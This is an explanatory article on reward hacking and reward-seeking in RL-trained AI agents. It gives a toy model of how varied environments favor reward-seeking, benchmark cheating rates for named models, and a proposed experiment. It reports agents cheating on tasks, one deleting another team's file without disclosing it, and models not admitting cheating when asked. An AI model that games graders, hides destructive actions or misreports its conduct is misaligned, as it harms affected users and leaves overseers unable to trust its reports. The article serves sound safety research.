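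A toy calculation shows how training in more environments could favor seeking reward over ordinary habits. Suppose that every success makes a strategy 10% stronger, that training provides 100 successes, and that seeking reward starts with a thousandth of the strength of a habit. If there is only one environment, both can grow at the same rate, so seeking reward never catches up. If there are ten environments, each needing its own habit, each habit gets ten successes and becomes 2.6 times stronger. Seeking reward can benefit from all 100 successes, which would make it almost 14,000 times stronger than it was at the start and about five times as strong as each habit.

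*Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model with a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it needed to dominate, but with enough variety it could dominate even if it started out very rare.

The same reasoning applies to any general strategy, including sincerely trying to do what the user wants, which also works in every environment with a sound grader. Seeking reward has an advantage only where the grader's scores differ from what the user wants, for example where a test accepts a fake solution. Better graders would remove this advantage, but they wouldn't penalise a reward-seeker that always guesses correctly what will be rewarded. If the two strategies earn the same reward, which one the model ends up with may depend on which was more common at the start.

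Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is "far from certain" that motives of this kind will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed. A model that takes the shortcut is then following instructions, so the reward no longer reinforces disobedience. Højmark and colleagues consider inoculation prompting only a partial remedy.

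### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

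| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

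This spread is strong evidence that RL doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. OpenAI's models have had a great deal of RL, yet they cheated least. Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so results can vary widely even within one company. The companies don't publish enough about their training to show what made the difference. It could be better graders, character training, penalties for cheating, or some combination.

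Even the lowest rate isn't negligible for agents that work all day. If each run has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs is about 55%.

Other tests have found a narrower spread. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from 475 runs per model on cybersecurity tasks. Among the models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. These models are older and the tasks are different, so the figures don't show how much the companies have improved since. When testers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked the models about their conduct, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

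A low rate of cheating doesn't show why a model behaves well. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of reward. A coding model that avoids faking a test result only because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it, and Gray Swan would correctly record that run as honest.

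Højmark and colleagues' method could help separate these explanations. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of GPT-6.2 Astra to hold opposite beliefs about whether their grader rewards cheating, then rerun Gray Swan's scenarios. If both copies still cheated in about 1% of runs, that would suggest the model's honesty doesn't depend on being graded for it. If one copy began to cheat often, the 0.8% cheating rate would mostly reflect what the model expects graders to reward.
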